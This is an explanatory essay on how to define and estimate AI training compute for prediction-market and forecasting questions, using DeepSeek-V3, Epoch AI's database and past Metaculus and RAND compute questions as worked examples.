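# Defining AI compute precisely enough for prediction markets

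## What compute measures, and what a market needs to settle

In the AI industry, "compute" usually means the arithmetic that computers do to build and run AI systems. It can also mean the machines that do this arithmetic or the money spent renting them. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, gets its abilities from training, in which a program feeds it text and adjusts its parameters (the billions of internal numbers that determine its output) until it predicts that text well. More arithmetic in training tends to produce a better model, so investors, governments and researchers want to know how much of it AI developers will use in the coming years.

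On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and the price serves as a probability. On a forecasting platform, people submit probabilities, and the operator scores them once the outcome is known. In both cases, someone must eventually look up a figure, and it needs to be the figure the forecasters had in mind. The two are easily mismatched for compute, because the word covers at least four quantities. One of the most popular with question writers is the amount of arithmetic in a single training run. Most developers do not publish this figure, so it is usually an outsider's estimate.

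### Operations, speed, hardware and price

The unit of work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), such as one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training compute is the number of FLOP used to train a model. Speed, measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), describes what a chip or a building full of chips can do, whether or not anyone is using them. People measure hardware by the number of chips or by the electrical power they draw, in megawatts. Price usually means dollars per GPU-hour, the rent for using one graphics processing unit (GPU) for an hour. Most AI training uses this type of chip.

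All four can be worked out for DeepSeek-V3, a language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, because DeepSeek published far more about it than is normal. The training run took roughly 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP (derived below). According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek used 2,048 H800 chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, made to comply with American export rules. At a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s per chip, the cluster's top speed was about 2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *Estimation*, part of the documentation for a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI, calculates a cluster's power by multiplying the chips' own power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and by a further factor, 1.08 in 2025, for cooling and other overheads. At 700 watts per chip, that gives 2.8 megawatts for DeepSeek's cluster. DeepSeek assumed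 a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost of the main stage of training at $5.3 million.

Nobody can convert one of these quantities into another without an extra assumption. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* goes from operations to dollars like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the work achieves. At 35%, the formula gives DeepSeek's $5.3 million. At 15%, the bottom of Epoch AI's assumed range for pre-training, the same operations would have cost $12.3 million. Hardware is also difficult to count because fleets mix chips of several generations. Analysts commonly convert them to H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same performance on a stated measure.

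Notation also causes confusion, because many writers use "FLOPS" for both the number of operations and the speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), written by the model's developers, gives its training compute as 250 "GFLOPS" per token, meaning work, and its training speed as 385 "TFLOPS", meaning work per second. Older papers measure work in petaFLOP/s-days. One petaFLOP/s-day is the work a machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s does in a day of 86,400 seconds, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about 38,000 petaFLOP/s-days. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* uses the convenient figure of 10^20 FLOP for this unit, which is 16% too high.

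Counts of the same computation can differ by a factor of two depending on how they treat the multiply-add, a single instruction in which a chip performs a multiplication and the addition that follows it. Some measuring software counts a multiply-add as one operation, while chip makers and Epoch AI count it as two. Epoch AI does not adjust for numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. It counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers, although the 8-bit operation takes far fewer resources.

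### Counting the operations

There are two standard ways to estimate training compute, and Epoch AI took both from OpenAI's *AI and Compute*. Counting operations is the easier to follow. For a language model the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split the training text into. If a developer trains the model on the same text more than once, the tokens count each time.

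The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter that training uses on each token. In the forward pass, the model makes a prediction. It multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. In the backward pass, the program works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it computes how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's input, which it needs in order to continue to the layer before. Each of these two computations takes about as many FLOP as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP per parameter. Adjusting the parameters adds little, because the program does it only once for a large batch of tokens.

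Some models use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token. In a mixture-of-experts model most parameters sit in separate blocks, the experts, and a small routing component sends each token to a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but a token passes through one expert that all tokens share and 8 of 256 others in each such layer, and meets only 37 billion parameters on its way. The formula wants these active parameters. With DeepSeek's 14.8 trillion tokens it gives:

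6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP

Anyone who put in the full 671 billion would get 6 × 10^25, eighteen times too much.

The estimate of 3.29 × 10^24 FLOP can be checked against a count by DeepSeek's own engineers. Zhao and colleagues put training compute at 250 billion FLOP per token, whereas the rule of thumb gives 6 × 37 billion, or 222 billion. The rule of thumb is based on the parameter count, so it leaves out the arithmetic attention uses to compare each token with the tokens before it. At 250 billion FLOP per token, the run comes to 3.70 × 10^24 FLOP. Training software often also counts comparisons with later tokens, which a language model doesn't use, and including them raises the total to about 4.1 × 10^24. The defensible totals therefore differ by about a quarter, even though this is one of the best-documented large training runs and the facts are public and undisputed.

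### Counting the chips and the hours

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute ≈ chips × time × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

Estimating compute from hardware suits cases where a developer has disclosed its hardware but not its model. The weak point is utilisation, because chips wait for data from memory and from one another, and few workloads divide evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI considers 30–50% typical for large training runs. Its earlier guide collected figures from 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA. Developers rarely disclose their utilisation. Epoch AI's *Records*, which describes the fields of the database, counts 63 of 3,731 models with a value for it.

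DeepSeek reports 2.664 million H800-hours for pre-training, the long main stage in which the model learns from general text. At the H800's peak speed for 16-bit numbers (the BF16 format) that is:

2.664 × 10^6 hours × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s = 9.49 × 10^24 FLOP

If the chips had run at peak speed without pausing, they would have done 9.49 × 10^24 operations. Training took 3.29 × 10^24, so utilisation was 35%, well within the usual range. But DeepSeek did most of its matrix multiplication in FP8, an 8-bit format in which the chip's peak speed is twice as high. Measured against that peak, utilisation was 17%. DeepSeek kept attention and some other sensitive parts in higher precision, so neither peak quite fits the run.

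Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives another figure, 23%, based on the same hours and nearly the same operation count. The analysis assumed that DeepSeek had the PCIe form of the H800, which plugs into an ordinary server. Lenovo Press lists that card at about three-quarters of the BF16 speed of the SXM form, which sits on a dedicated board. Zhao and colleagues have since confirmed that DeepSeek's chips are SXM. The error did not affect the estimate of total compute, which was based on counting operations, but it would have affected an estimate based on the hardware.

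Using the speeds on data sheets can cause a larger error. StorageReview's *How DeepSeek R1 overcame hardware limitations to deliver AI breakthroughs* lists the H800 SXM at 1,979 teraFLOP/s in BF16 and 3,958 in FP8 (a teraFLOP/s is 10^12 FLOP/s), double the speeds used above. The same numbers appear in AMAX's *HPC Datasheet NVIDIA H200* (2024), a copy of Nvidia's sheet for a related chip, with the footnote "With sparsity." Nvidia's chips can skip zeros that fall in a fixed pattern, and Nvidia advertises the speed they reach when half of the values are zero, but ordinary training does not use such a pattern.

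The table shows how each choice of peak changes the figures for DeepSeek-V3. The last column gives the estimate a forecaster would make if they knew the chip-hours but not the model's size, and assumed 30–50% utilisation.

| Peak speed used | TeraFLOP/s per chip | Implied utilisation | Estimate at 30–50% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SXM, BF16 | 989 | 35% | 2.8–4.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| PCIe, FP8 | 1,500 | 23% | 4.3–7.2 × 10^24 FLOP |
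| SXM, FP8 | 1,979 | 17% | 5.7–9.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| SXM, FP8 with sparsity | 3,958 | 9% | 11–19 × 10^24 FLOP |

Only the BF16 row is correct. The bottom row would put DeepSeek-V3 above 10^25 FLOP, a threshold European law uses to identify the most powerful models.

The two methods agree here because the 35% utilisation was calculated by dividing the operation count by the hardware's capacity, so they are not independent checks on each other. DeepSeek's reported training speed of 385 teraFLOP/s per chip was evidently calculated from the operation count too. Multiplying 250 billion FLOP per token by the 272.8 billion tokens that the cluster processed per day, then dividing by 2,048 chips and 86,400 seconds, gives the same speed. A direct measurement would need a profiler, which is software that monitors the chips as they run, and Epoch AI found that profilers can over- or undercount badly.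 Meta's Llama 2 70B offers a somewhat better test, because its utilisation was assumed to be a round 40%. Epoch AI gets 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP from the chip-hours and 8.4 × 10^23 from parameters and tokens, a difference of 9%.

Counting operations by formula omits attention, as noted above, and any arithmetic that the chips repeat. DeepSeek, for example, saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recomputing them in the backward pass, and the formula does not include that recomputation. Chip-hours include the time for repeated work, but they also include idle time, so separating the two requires a utilisation figure. Both methods cover only the run they are applied to. DeepSeek used another 124,000 GPU-hours to teach the model to handle longer texts and for post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant, and it states that its totals exclude earlier research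 and trial runs. Which of these stages count as "training compute" depends on the definition, and legislators and forecasters have not all chosen the same one. When the available details allow either method, Epoch AI prefers to count operations because a hardware estimate usually requires a guess at utilisation.

### How questions pay or score

The simplest question is binary, such as whether a developer will announce a model trained with more than some number of FLOP before the end of the year. On a real-money market, a Yes contract pays one dollar if this happens and nothing otherwise. Someone who thinks the chance is 40% and can buy at 30 cents expects to gain 10 cents on each contract, and such buying pushes the price towards what traders believe. A scoring platform replaces the payment with a formula. One is the Brier score, the squared distance between forecast and outcome, where lower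 is better. A forecast of 40% scores 0.36 if the event happens and 0.16 if it does not. Other platforms use the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the true outcome. Under either rule, forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe.

Numeric questions ask for the quantity itself. Markets often split the range into brackets, or list a series of thresholds, each with its own binary contract. A scalar contract instead pays in proportion to where the result falls between two limits. The choice of scale matters a great deal for compute. Suppose the contract pays nothing at 10^25 FLOP and a dollar at 10^27. A result of 10^26 pays 50 cents on a logarithmic scale and 9 cents on a linear one. Scoring platforms ask forecasters for a probability distribution and reward them for the probability they placed near the true value.

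A date question asks when something will first happen. The writer must specify which date counts, because a training run ends months before the developer announces the model, and an outside estimate of its compute may appear later still. The writer must also include an outcome for "not before the question closes".

On a real-money market such as Kalshi or Polymarket, a vague rule can cost traders money, and the losing side has good reason to dispute the wording. A developer's employees may already know the answer, and the people who compile the estimate may be able to change it. Corrections to the figure come too late once the operator has paid the winners. Manifold uses play money. Anyone can write a question there and normally decides its outcome, so the site has room for questions that need judgement, but also for poorly thought-out ones. Metaculus and RAND's forecasting platform have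 no trading. Their staff edit questions before publication and can annul a question if its source fails, leaving every forecast on it unscored. A mistaken resolution is less serious on these platforms because staff can recompute the scores.

### What the resolution criteria have to fix

Resolution criteria are the written rules that decide which outcome counts as true. Suppose someone asks whether DeepSeek used more than 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3. The answer is no if we multiply parameters by tokens by six, which gives 3.29 × 10^24, but yes if we use the engineers' own figure for FLOP per token, which gives 3.70 × 10^24. The answer depends on the method because the question doesn't specify how to count FLOP.

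Setting the threshold in petaFLOP/s-days would not have helped. A threshold of 35,000 petaFLOP/s-days is 3.02 × 10^24 FLOP under the exact conversion and 3.5 × 10^24 under the rounded one, and the rule-of-thumb estimate of 3.29 × 10^24 falls between them. The result can also depend on which training is counted. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which is DeepSeek-V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. Epoch AI estimated that the first phase of that training used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, with a factor-of-two uncertainty in one of the inputs. Adding this to the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 gives about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above 3.5 × 10^24. A question about "DeepSeek's model" rather than DeepSeek-V3 could therefore resolve differently depending on whether R1's further training counts.

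Naming a resolution source, the publication or body whose figure settles the question, removes most of these difficulties, but it also changes what people are forecasting. If the criteria defer to a particular database, traders are predicting what its maintainers will enter, and a trader who has worked out the true figure can still lose. Most question writers accept this, and I think they are right to if the alternative is an argument about attention matrices. They still have to say when the source will be read and whether later revisions count, because estimates of compute do get revised, as the discovery about DeepSeek's chips suggests they should.

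The last part is the fallback, which applies if the source has no figure on the day, has shut down, or has changed its method. The writer can name a second source, have the operator void the question and return the stakes, or appoint a resolution council. A council is a panel, named in advance, whose members study the evidence and settle the question with their best estimate. It can take on questions that no publication will ever answer, such as the size of the largest training run in the world in 2030, including runs that developers do not disclose. But it needs people willing to do the work years later, and its verdict is a judgement, so forecasters must guess at the panel's methods as well as the facts. That is tolerable when reputations are at stake, but much less so with money.

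### Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI's database is the obvious candidate for resolving markets on training compute, because it is public and covers many developers under one set of definitions. For each model, it lists who made it and when, its parameters, the size of its training text, the chips and hours used to train it, its training compute, and notes on where each figure came from. Of the 3,731 models, 1,429 (38%) have a value for training compute. Some of those values come directly from developers, and Epoch AI's staff work out others by the two methods above. If a developer has disclosed too little for either method, the staff may infer compute from the model's test scores, by fitting curves to models whose scores and compute are both known.

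A model can enter the database if it is reliably documented and has learned from data. According to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, staff mark a model as notable if it meets one of several tests: more than 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, the best performance of its time on a recognised task, historical importance, or a training cost above both $1 million and 1% of the cost of the most expensive run to date. They can also admit a model at their discretion. They aim to add prominent releases within days, but less prominent ones can take months.

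These rules matter most for questions about how many models have passed a compute threshold. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) lists at least 324 models likely to be above 10^23 FLOP, of which 156 were notable. For 2023, it counts 70 notable base models, 44 of which had a compute figure. It treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model because R1 was not trained from scratch. A contract on "the number of models above 10^23 FLOP" could therefore settle at very different values even if no one disputed any of the compute estimates.

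The definitions also change. A 2024 version of Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide* set the citation test at 1,000. Epoch AI's *Changelog* notes a clarification of the "frontier model" label in May 2025, but the current pages still disagree. *Records* reserves the label for the top 5 models by training compute at their release, while Epoch AI's *Overview* reserves it for the top 10. More awkwardly, *Records* defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples), while *Estimation* puts fine-tuning compute in a separate column. These differences don't hurt a researcher looking for a trend, but a market that settles on the database needs the wording from a particular day and a saved copy of it.

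Every record also has a confidence rating. Since June 2024, Epoch AI has defined the ratings numerically, as 90% intervals: "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 30. The rating applies to the least certain of compute, parameters and data. An estimate that needs only a guess at utilisation still counts as Confident. The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, is an example of Likely because it could be off by a factor of 4, as the developers did not report the numerical precision. The entry for OpenAI's GPT-4 relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time, and is rated Speculative.

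These are wide margins for a contract with a sharp threshold. If the recorded figure is 50% above the threshold and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a Confident rating implies a probability of a little over 70% that the true figure is also above the threshold. For a Speculative rating, the probability is about 58%. In either case, the contract pays in full if its rules base settlement on the recorded central estimate.

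## Metaculus's question on the largest training run

"AI and Compute" (OpenAI, 2018) measured the compute used in the largest training runs in petaFLOP/s-days and found that it had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The first published version gave 3.5 months, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* quotes. The total rise was more than 300,000-fold. It would have been only 12-fold if compute had doubled every 18 months, which OpenAI gave as the pace of Moore's law (the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip). OpenAI plotted well-known results whose developers had disclosed enough for an estimate, so the data exclude runs that companies kept secret.

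A doubling time of 3.4 months means growth of about 11.5 times a year, but the largest training run soon grew more slowly than that. A forum post, *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, counts less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, after about ten in the previous three years. Staying on OpenAI's trend would have taken a run with roughly 100 times the compute of GPT-3. The post estimates that such a run would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, while GPT-3 itself may have cost $5–12 million.

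Later estimates show slower growth. The background notes to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model*, a question about passing a compute threshold, cite 2022 research that covered a broader set of models and found a doubling time of about six months for 2012 to 2022. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) gives growth of 4.4 times a year for models since 2010. The latest estimate, in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), is 5 times a year since 2020 (90% interval 4 to 6), or a doubling every 5.2 months, but it covers only frontier language models.

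Over two years, the 3.4-month doubling time implies 130-fold growth and the latest estimate implies 25-fold. Even a forecaster with the right growth rate can misjudge the record on a particular day, because the record moves in jumps. On OpenAI's chart, a new run took the lead about once a year, so the answer for a given date can depend on a single announcement.

### The results so far

In January 2021, Metaculus began asking forecasters to predict the record directly. *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is a group of numeric questions with the same wording and different dates. Forecasting closed in March 2025, and Metaculus scheduled the final resolution for the end of 2030. Two of the dates have clear results. The table shows Metaculus's aggregate forecast when each question closed, about a year before the first date and 22 months before the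 second.

| Date | Result, petaFLOP/s-days | Result, FLOP | Median forecast | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January 2022 | 13,542 | 1.17 × 10^24 | 16,229 | 8,407–31,621 |
| February 2023 | 31,713 | 2.74 × 10^24 | 57,278 | 26,933–116,672 |

Metaculus doesn't name a model with either result. Multiplying the results by 8.64 × 10^19 gives almost exactly 1.17 × 10^24 and 2.74 × 10^24, so the staff evidently converted them from FLOP estimates rounded to three figures.

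It is unclear which date a third result, 321,000 petaFLOP/s-days (about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP), belongs to. One copy of the Metaculus page gives a result of 13.5k beside quartile forecasts of 7,718, 16,980 and 37,330. Another copy gives 321k beside the same quartiles and the same two scores, so both appear to show the question for January 2022. However, the most compute "ever used" cannot fall, so it cannot have been 321,000 in January 2022 and 31,713 a year later. The two results also could not have produced the same scores, which depend on how much probability forecasters placed near the outcome. A bell curve fitted to the quartiles on a logarithmic scale puts more than twenty times as much probability near 13,500 as near 321,000. Metaculus does not explain the larger number, and nothing ties it to a particular model or to a later date.

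The median forecasts for the two clear results were 20% and 81% too high, though both results fell within the middle half of the forecast. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions, including these two, and concluded that forecasters had overestimated progress on compute and underestimated it on benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI systems can do. This is weak evidence about forecasts of training runs, because only two of his ten compute questions concerned them. Six were about the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers, which, as Prieto points out, mostly run numerical simulations. The other two were about the performance of graphics cards per dollar, and forecasts on these were the furthest off of the ten when card prices jumped after the pandemic.

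The median forecast for one later date is 71.9 million petaFLOP/s-days, or about 6 × 10^27 FLOP. The lower and upper quartiles are 7.02 million and 1.1 billion petaFLOP/s-days, more than 150-fold apart. The largest run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 5.8 million petaFLOP/s-days.

### What counts as an experiment

The phrase "AI experiment" could mean many things, and forecasters had faced this kind of problem before. Around 2019, Metaculus ran earlier questions on the largest run by a published system and on whether OpenAI's trend would continue. A group of forecasters held an online workshop on one of these questions, whether by 2024 there would have been a two-year interval in which the trend did not double. They began by listing what they did not understand about the wording, and recorded the answers they got.

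They first asked which date counted. OpenAI had trained OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, over ten months, using 800 petaFLOP/s-days of compute. A run that long can easily start before a deadline and end after it. The answer was the date of the first public announcement, rather than the end of training or the publication of a paper.

Another participant asked whether an experiment meant one training run or the whole project to achieve a goal, such as mastering the game of Go. The term meant the training of one particular system. It excluded architecture search, in which developers try different model designs, and trial runs to choose the training settings. This definition still leaves unclear whether the total for a model like DeepSeek's R1 includes the training of DeepSeek-V3.

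The hardest case was one in which developers didn't disclose their compute. Suppose experiment A uses 1 FLOP, B uses 1.01, and C looks as though it used 1,000, but C's developers haven't published a figure. The answer was that an order-of-magnitude estimate would sometimes be good enough, but that the question might sometimes resolve as ambiguous or have to wait for more information. All three options are reasonable, but the answer included no rule for choosing between them. Someone would have to choose after seeing the candidate experiments, when forecasters would already know which choice favoured them.

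Most participants who gave a probability put the chance of a two-year interval without a doubling at 10–30%. If the forum post's count for 2018 to 2021 is right, such an interval occurred. The question writers later used a related question, about growth of less than 32-fold in two years, as an example of poor design. Forecasters could answer it by looking at how often anyone attempts a very large experiment, while the writers had wanted them to think about the economics and engineering behind the trend.

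### Asking for an estimate instead

Another way to avoid a long wait for resolution is to ask what a particular person will predict. In June 2020, Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020) asked forecasters what "Buck's informed prediction" of the compute in the largest run before 2030 would be, referring to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. The question closed after eight days, and Metaculus planned to resolve it on 26 July, so forecasters would have had their scores within a month instead of ten years. The median of the 23 forecasters was 12.3, and the middle half of their forecasts ran from 9.0 to 16.4. Metaculus does not show the unit beside the forecast. The question resolved as ambiguous, again without a stated reason. It depended on one person producing a usable number on time, which is a risk even when no one disputes the facts.

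In October 2022, Metaculus opened *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used in large AI training runs* (2022) as a successor to the petaFLOP/s-day series. Forecasting is due to stay open until January 2123. Stating the answer in FLOP removes one conversion, but a writer who copies figures between sources still has to check the unit. For example, Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) republishes Epoch AI's estimates in petaFLOP. A petaFLOP is 10^15 operations, and a petaFLOP/s-day is 86,400 times larger.

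The more important change is the word "estimated". The earlier question was about the most compute anyone had ever used, which may be secret, while the new one is about the highest estimate. The median of an early set of Metaculus forecasts was 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with quartiles of 1.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^25, and the forecast probability of more than 10^26 was 8.5%.

### Late disclosure and revised estimates

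One workshop participant said that developers reveal most experiments only one to three years later. With compute growing fivefold a year, the largest published training run would use a fifth as much compute as the actual largest if the delay were one year, and less than a hundredth as much if it were three.

GPT-4 shows how much this can matter. OpenAI released it in March 2023, a month after the second date in the table, so its training was almost certainly over by that date. Tamay (2022) had asked Metaculus forecasters in advance *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4*. They forecast 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the question resolved at 2.1 × 10^25 in October 2023. The resolved figure equals 243,000 petaFLOP/s-days, nearly eight times the record Metaculus had accepted for February 2023.

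The accepted record can stand if runs count from their first public announcement, because GPT-4 was announced too late. If they count from the end of training, GPT-4 probably held the record already, and the forecasters' median would be too low instead of too high. That median, 57,278, was 81% above the accepted result but would be too low by a factor of four against GPT-4, which is also well above the forecasters' upper quartile.

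Estimates can also come down. In 2019 a forecaster quoted a figure of 28,000 petaFLOP/s-days for AlphaStar, Google DeepMind's StarCraft II system, and extrapolated from it to more than 200,000 by July 2020. (The workshop's notes put AlphaStar at 10–25 petaFLOP/s-days, apparently meaning thousands.) The 28,000 figure is twice the record that Metaculus later accepted for January 2022, and it equals about four times Avogadro's number (6.02 × 10^23) in operations. Yet Metaculus's *Will an AI be trained using an Avogadro's number of operations* (2019) resolved No for the end of 2019, although the community had given Yes a 70% chance. Metaculus must have used a much lower figure for AlphaStar or left it out. A market that paid out on the 2019 estimate would have relied on a number that Metaculus's later results contradict.

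A record is especially sensitive to errors of this kind because it is the highest of several estimates, and an overestimate is more likely to be the highest. Suppose five runs were the same size, and each estimate had an independent error matching Epoch AI's "Confident" rating (90% of errors within a factor of 3). The highest estimate would typically be about twice the true size, or about five times with errors matching the "Likely" rating.

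The order of the runs can also be uncertain. Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP* lists 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.4 × 10^25 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Epoch staff inferred the first figure from the model's test scores, and the second draws on Anthropic's comments about cost. The figures differ by 6%, so a small revision to either could reverse their order.

### A fixed day or the best later estimate

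Suppose someone wants to write a contract on the largest training run up to the end of 2027. A fixed-day rule could say:

*The contract settles on the highest training-compute estimate in the named database at noon UTC on 31 January 2028, among models announced by 31 December 2027. Later changes do not count.*

A rule that waits could say:

*The contract settles on the best estimate available on 31 December 2030 of the largest training run completed by 31 December 2027, whenever the developer announced it.*

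For February 2023, the fixed-day rule would probably have given a figure close to the accepted 2.74 × 10^24 FLOP, while the waiting rule would have given 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP or more.

The fixed-day rule settles quickly and leaves little to dispute, but its answer depends on how promptly someone updates the source. In April 2026, Our World in Data dated the last update of its chart to 12 March 2025 and the next to May 2026. At fivefold growth a year, the record would rise almost sixfold in the thirteen months since that update. The same page listed 7 March 2026 as the date Our World in Data retrieved the underlying figures, so a contract that referred to "the latest data" could have caused a dispute over which date applied. A contract can avoid this by using a saved copy of the source database or by naming the original publisher instead of a republisher.

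Waiting gets closer to what most people mean by the largest run, but it ties up traders' money. At 4% interest, a dollar due in three years is worth 89 cents today, so even a $1 contract that everyone considered certain to pay would trade at about that price unless the exchange paid interest on stakes. Waiting also may not help, because a developer might never disclose its compute. The rule therefore needs a deadline, which makes it a fixed-day rule with a longer delay.

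A delay of weeks is better for a real-money contract, provided its title includes "highest published estimate" so that traders know what they are buying. A scoring platform can wait two or three years because nobody's money is tied up. It could also score both versions, and the difference between the results would show how much compute became public late.

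## Questions on whether a model has passed 10^26 or 10^27 operations

Metaculus closed its 10^26 FLOP question without an answer, and later questions on 10^27 and on Chinese runs have gaps in their rules that could cause similar trouble. Threshold questions should still be easier to settle than questions about the largest training run, because nobody has to rank the runs and a rough estimate is enough if a model is far above the threshold. Epoch AI estimates that the first model above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, and that its successor, Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26.

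### A threshold that belonged to the government

In February 2024, Metaculus opened *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained*, a question with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and a deadline at the end of 2025. Its 31 forecasters gave Yes a 90% chance. Because of the verb "deem", they were predicting an official act rather than a training run. A company could have trained a model with ten times that much compute without making the answer Yes, as long as the government said nothing about it.

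The 10^26 figure almost certainly came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and set a lower limit for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, according to All-In Predictions (2025), a site that checks forecasts made on a podcast. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recounts that the order told AI companies to test new models for safety and share the results with the government before release. The government therefore had a way to learn about very large runs and a reason to take a position on them.

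President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question the same day. It gave no reason beside the result, but the timing means the revocation was almost certainly why. Metaculus also resolved *Will the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) as Yes that day. On that question, forecasters had given an 89% chance that the government would revoke or materially amend the order before November 2028.

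Metaculus could have kept the question open instead of annulling it. The title does not mention the order, and an agency could still have declared that some model had passed 10^26. Metaculus could have waited until the end of 2025 and resolved No if no agency had. The choice changes what a forecaster should predict from the start. Suppose the order has a 60% chance of surviving, Yes has a 90% chance if it does, and the government stays silent if it doesn't. The right forecast is 54% if revocation leads to No, but 90% if it leads to annulment, because forecasts are then scored only if the order survives. Someone who saw the revocation coming and lowered their forecast gained nothing, and a reader could easily have mistaken a forecast that assumed the order's survival for an unconditional one.

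Grok 3 came out within weeks of the annulment. If the question had used Epoch AI's estimates, it would have resolved Yes by May 2025, when Epoch AI described Grok 3 as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations.

Governments can also change a threshold without abolishing it, and Metaculus' *Will the FLOPs thresholds outlined in the US Executive Order* asked forecasters about such a change. Trump's 2026 order on AI would be even harder to build a question on, because traders cannot price a contract that depends on a secret threshold. Transformer's *Trump’s AI executive order was inevitable* describes a voluntary scheme in which companies share new models with the government, which tests whether the models' hacking abilities reach a classified level.

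### RAND's rules for 10^27

The RAND Forecasting Initiative avoided this dependence on the government in the question it opened on 17 September 2025. Forecasters give separate probabilities that an American developer and a non-American developer will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027. Both answers can be Yes. In mid-December 2025, the consensus in the initiative's *Forecasted Questions* was 81% for an American developer and 55% for a non-American one. The question remains open until the deadline.

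Staff settle each question using direct statements by the developer or Epoch AI's estimates, and the developer's statement takes precedence if they conflict. This is sensible because the developer knows what it did, but developers do not always give a number. Inflection AI said that Inflection-2.5 used 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which comes to 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP using Epoch AI's own estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI nevertheless recorded 1.0 × 10^25, reasoning that Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2 and so must have used at least as much compute. If RAND had asked whether the model exceeded 10^25 FLOP, the answer would have depended on whether a percentage of another company's secret figure counts as a "direct statement". It would also have depended on how staff interpreted "at least", because a model recorded at exactly 10^25 does not exceed that threshold.

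A developer might also give a figure for pre-training alone. RAND's criteria don't specify which training stages count, so a developer's figure of 8 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training could replace an Epoch AI total of 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP that includes later stages.

RAND ignores Epoch AI's confidence ratings, so an estimate labelled "Speculative" can resolve a question just as one labelled "Confident" can. Without this rule, few closed models would qualify. But some estimates are only one point within a wide range. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic probably trained Claude Opus 4 with between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and it records 1.5 × 10^26. That entry would resolve a question about 10^26 as Yes, even though the threshold lies inside the range.

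A model's publication date in Epoch AI's database must be no later than 31 May 2027. A training run that ends in April does not count if the developer announces the model in June. Epoch AI defines the publication date as the date of "publication, announcement, or release", three events that may be months apart. If Epoch AI knows only the month, it enters the 15th, and if it knows only the year, it enters 1 July. A model known only to have come out in 2027 would therefore miss RAND's deadline even if it came out in January.

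RAND also resolves the question retroactively. If Epoch AI publishes its estimate three months after a qualifying model appears, RAND resolves the question as of the date the model appeared and does not score forecasts made in between, so forecasters gain nothing by waiting for leaks about a model that is already out. An employee who knows the size of the training run before the announcement still has an advantage.

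RAND will void the question if it later turns out that a model published before 17 September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP. This keeps forecasters from being scored on an event that had already happened without their knowing. However, the clause applies even if a newer model has since clearly passed the threshold, so revising Grok 4's compute figure to twice its current value could void two years of correct forecasts.

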